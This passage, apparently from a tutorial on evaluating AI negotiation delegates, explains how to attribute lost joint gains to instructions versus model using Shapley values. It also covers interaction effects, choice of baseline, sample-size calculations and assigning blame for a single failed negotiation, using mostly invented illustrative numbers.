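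### Where the 20 points went

A failed negotiation wastes 120 points and an even split wastes 40. Multiplying each loss by how often it occurs shows how the two groups lost their points.

| | Lost to failed negotiations | Lost to even splits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Delegates | 36 | 8 | 44 |

The delegates lost 24 more points than people did by failing to agree, but 4 fewer by splitting issues evenly. Their completed deals were worth 108.6 points on average, compared with 106.7 for people. An evaluator who looked only at completed deals would conclude that delegation helped.

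Suppose the researchers test a second set of delegates. The first set was told to concede as little as possible. The second has neutral instructions and a better model, and it trades efficiently in 85% of cases, splits evenly in 10% and fails in 5%. It averages 110 points, 14 more than people achieve in person. Delegation now recovers 14 of the 24 points that people lose through their own bargaining. It can't recover any of the 40 points, because no delegate can give the whole budget to both A and B.

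### Dividing a loss between instructions and model

The second set of delegates earns 34 points more than the first, but the researchers changed two things at once. To find out how much each change matters, they also need to test the other two combinations.

| Instructions | Model | Efficient trade | Even split | No deal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Better | 85% | 10% | 5% | 110 |
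| Harsh | Better | 80% | 10% | 10% | 104 |
| Neutral | Worse | 60% | 30% | 10% | 96 |
| Harsh | Worse | 50% | 20% | 30% | 76 |

One way to divide the 34 points is to start with the best combination and change one factor at a time. If the instructions change first, the average falls from 110 to 104, and then the worse model lowers it to 76. This order attributes 6 points to the instructions and 28 to the model. If the model changes first, the average falls to 96 and then to 76, which attributes 14 points to the model and 20 to the instructions. So the instructions seem to matter either much less than the model or somewhat more, depending on the order of the changes, which is arbitrary.

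*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) discusses the same problem in explaining why two forecasts differ. Replacing the inputs in sequence, called a "walk", always accounts for the whole difference, but the order can greatly change how much of it is attributed to each input.

The *Shapley value* is the average over all possible orders. The instructions get (6 + 20)/2 = 13 points and the model gets (28 + 14)/2 = 21, which add up to 34.

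Shapley (1953) introduced the method in *A Value for n-Person Games* to measure what each player contributes to a group. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To explain a difference between two results, researchers treat each factor that changed as a player. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) does this for changes in data, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to credit the members of a team of language-model agents.

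For n factors, the formula is:

share of factor i = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [L(S and i) − L(S)]

L(S) is the loss when only the factors in the set S are at their worse setting, and s is the number of factors in S. The sum runs over every set that leaves out factor i. In the example, the loss is 6 with only the harsh instructions, 14 with only the worse model, and 34 with both. Each weight is ½, so the instructions' share is ½ × 6 + ½ × (34 − 14) = 13.

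Each extra factor doubles the number of combinations to test, so adding the delegates' information as a third factor would require eight instead of four.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the rules that lead to this formula. The shares add up to the total. Two factors that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing. When two games are added together, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four rules.

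Kumar and colleagues doubt the last rule because adding two games together seldom means much. In a negotiation, though, the sum has a clear meaning, since the joint gain is A's gain plus B's gain. An evaluator can therefore work out the shares for each principal separately, and they will add up to the shares for the pair.

### What the average hides

If the principals start with the worst combination, softening the instructions recovers 20 points and upgrading the model recovers 28. Doing both recovers 34, not 48, because either change also removes some of the damage that the two factors do together. The shares of 13 and 21 therefore don't measure what anyone would gain by fixing one factor. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to Shapley values in general, since the effect of changing one factor is only one of the numbers averaged.

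Harsh instructions alone lead to a loss of 6 points and the worse model alone to a loss of 14, but together they lead to a loss of 34. The extra 14 points are an *interaction*, a loss that arises only when both factors are present. Perhaps only the better model can detect when a tough opening is about to end the talks. The Shapley value assigns half of these 14 points to each factor, so a reader who sees only the final shares can't tell that there was an interaction.

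In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) also object to the equal split. In their example, a loan applicant's score improves after the applicant opens a checking account and clears a bad credit history, and part of the improvement requires both. They argue that if that part appears only once the account is open, the account deserves more than half the credit. Their method changes each factor in small steps to see how the interaction builds up. An evaluator could do this with instructions by making them gradually harsher, but there is no natural halfway point between two models.

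An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to language-model agents. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model, a prompt telling the agent to reflect on its own work had a Shapley value of 0.004 on a question-answering test scored from 0 to 1. Adding the prompt lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212 when the agent had tools, but raised it from 0.217 to 0.271 when the agent had tools and structured reasoning. Over ten repeated runs, the average loss in the first case was 0.040 and the average gain in the second was 0.005, so the loss is well supported but the gain may be chance.

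The order sometimes makes little difference. The clinic experiment by Paliskara and colleagues is a real example of the four combinations, with the share of successful cases as the outcome.

| | Clearest instructions | Original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.3% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.8% | 65.3% |

The success rate falls by 30 points from the best combination to the worst. The original instructions account for 24.8 or 26.5 points, depending on which factor is changed first, and the weaker model accounts for the other 5.2 or 3.5. The Shapley shares average the two orders, giving about 26 and 4 points. This averaging loses very little information because the interaction is less than 2 points.

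Those shares depend on which instructions the researchers count as the improved version. In another set, "look once, then act" replaced the instruction to act on what another caller says about a patient. With that set, Sonnet 5 reached only 82.9%, while Opus 5 stayed at about 94–95%. Using that set as the starting point roughly doubles the model's share, to between 8 and 9 points.

The simplest safeguard is to publish the average for every combination next to the shares. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Shapley value for economic models but praises a study that used a single order and reported how the results changed under others. It adds that percentages can mislead when a factor's share is negative. For example, if the better model had made the result 6 points worse and neutral instructions had made it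 40 points better, the instructions would account for 118% of the 34-point improvement.

### Why 20 and 34 answer different questions

Both figures describe the first set of delegates, which earned 76 points. That was 20 fewer than people negotiating in person, who earned 96, and 34 fewer than the best delegates tested, which earned 110. Kumar and colleagues cite research showing that people explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened. The same event therefore needs a different explanation when the contrast changes.

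Someone choosing between negotiating in person and using these delegates needs the 20-point figure. Someone who will delegate anyway, or a developer looking for improvements, needs the 34-point figure. The 14-point difference is a benefit that better delegates would have brought but that the principals wouldn't have gained by negotiating in person.

The Shapley shares of 13 and 21 divide the 34 points. Scaling them down to divide the 20-point loss from delegation would be a mistake, because direct play isn't one of the four combinations used to calculate them. The table of combinations is more useful for explaining that loss. With neutral instructions, the worse model earns 96, the same as people playing directly. With harsh instructions, the better model earns 104. Delegation leaves the principals worse off only when harsh instructions are combined with the worse model, so correcting either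 factor would eliminate the loss.

A share also doesn't show who is responsible for a factor. If A and B asked for hard bargaining themselves, they chose the instructions that lost them 13 points. If the company selling the delegates wrote the harsh wording as a default, the company is responsible for that loss.

### Reading several baselines together

The next table adds a shared agent to the comparison. Each row gives invented results from the same game, where the largest possible joint gain is 120.

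| People | Delegates | Shared agent | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 117 | 118 | Opposed preferences explain nearly everything the principals missed |
| 96 | 96 | 118 | Bargaining as separate parties is costly, with or without delegates |
| 96 | 76 | 118 | Delegation hurts, and a shared agent would avoid the damage |
| 96 | 76 | 78 | Delegation hurts, probably because of the model, its instructions or its information |
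| 96 | 110 | 118 | Delegation helps, and a shared agent would help more |
| 96 | 110 | 90 | Delegation helps, but only with separate delegates |

In the second row, the delegates waste 22 points compared with a shared agent but do no harm compared with direct play. Both comparisons are correct, and which one matters depends on whether A and B would accept a shared agent. In the fifth row, an evaluator using only the shared-agent baseline would report a loss of 8 points, even though the delegates leave their principals 14 points better off.

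Teams of Opus 5 agents sharing a token budget achieved 30% of the best possible value, and a single coordinator achieved 64%. Nobody measured what the users would have achieved without AI, so that column is missing, and the results could fit the second, third or fifth row depending on its value.

A gap between separate delegates and a shared agent can also come from how the delegates communicate. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 69.5% of cases when they could message each other and in 81.0% of the same cases when they couldn't. The second figure is much closer to the coordinator's overall 84.3%. Both teams could read and write shared patient notes. Turning off direct messages might therefore remove most of the apparent disadvantage of separate agents, although this didn't hold for every model.

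### How many negotiations the comparison needs

Because each negotiation in the invented game is worth 120, 80 or 0 points, results vary widely around their average. The variance is the average of the squared results minus the square of the average. For people it is 10,560 − 9,216 = 1,344, and for delegates it is 8,480 − 5,776 = 2,704. With n independent negotiations in each group, the standard error of the gap between them is

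√((1,344 + 2,704) / n) ≈ 63.6 / √n

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. The table shows the interval for an observed gap of 20.

| Negotiations in each group | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | −8 to 48 |
| 40 | 0 to 40 |
| 80 | 6 to 34 |
| 200 | 11 to 29 |

With 40 negotiations per group, the interval around an observed gap of 20 just excludes zero before rounding. If the true gap is 20, the observed gap will be smaller about half the time, and a study of this size would then miss it. About 80 negotiations per group give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and about 107 give a 90% chance. The evaluator needs more negotiations if the same people negotiate repeatedly.

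Delegates are much cheaper to test than people, so the groups don't have to be the same size. With 1,000 delegate negotiations, about 30 negotiations between people would give the same 80% chance, as long as the delegates represent many different principals.

In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, access to the Delegate raised the group's share of the ideal gain by 0.084, with a standard error of 0.040 and a 95% interval from about 0.006 to 0.162. An 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size would require a standard error of 0.030. The experiment would then need about 1.8 times as many groups, or roughly 144 with the Delegate and 128 without AI, even before correcting for the other two comparisons.

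Detecting an interaction requires still more data. With 80 negotiations for each of the four combinations in the invented example, the estimated shares would be 13 ± 9 for the instructions and 21 ± 9 for the model, but the interaction would be 14 ± 17. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a study would need about 250 negotiations per combination, or 1,000 in all. A study can therefore be large enough to estimate the average shares but too small to detect an interaction that those averages don't show.

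All these intervals cover only the kinds of variation the researchers sampled. Erdogan and colleagues note that the intervals in their disclosure experiments reflect differences between markets, not between a model's repeated responses to the same prompt.

### One failed negotiation

Suppose A and B used the first set of delegates, the talks failed, and A wants to know whether delegation caused the failure. A can't tell from the average loss of 20 points. A and B each lost the 60 points they would have gained from an efficient trade, or nothing if they would have failed in person too.

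The failure rates allow only a rough answer. Out of 100 pairs, 30 fail with these delegates and 10 would fail in person. If those 10 are all among the 30, delegation caused 20 of the 30 failures. If none of them are, delegation caused all 30 and prevented 10 others. The probability that delegation caused a randomly chosen failure is therefore between two thirds and one. A larger experiment of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because each pair negotiates either in person or through delegates, and we can't observe what would have happened the other way. The range may also be wrong for A and B, for example if they have quarrelled over every budget for years.

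The shares of 13 and 21 also don't help divide the blame for this failure between the instructions and the model. Changing either one alone would lower the number of failures from 30 to 10. Each change would prevent at least 20 of the 30 failures, so there must be at least 10 that either change alone would have prevented. In those cases, both the harsh instructions and the worse model were necessary for the failure, so it makes no sense to call one of them 38% responsible.

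In other cases, either factor alone may have been enough to cause the failure. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar example from the philosophy of explanation, in which a beetle has two mutations and either one would make its wings grow longer at certain temperatures, so neither is necessary. If A and B's failure is like this, correcting only the instructions or only the model would not have saved the deal. At most 10 of the 30 failures can be of this kind, since only 10 pairs fail when just one factor is at its worse setting.

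*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) applies the Shapley value to a change in a single case, but this requires knowing how that case would turn out under each combination of causes. For delegates, researchers can estimate this by rerunning A and B's negotiation many times with each combination. If the negotiation fails in 90% of runs with the original delegates and in 5% with neutral instructions, the instructions were very probably a cause. Researchers can't rerun direct play this way, because A and B would remember the previous attempt.
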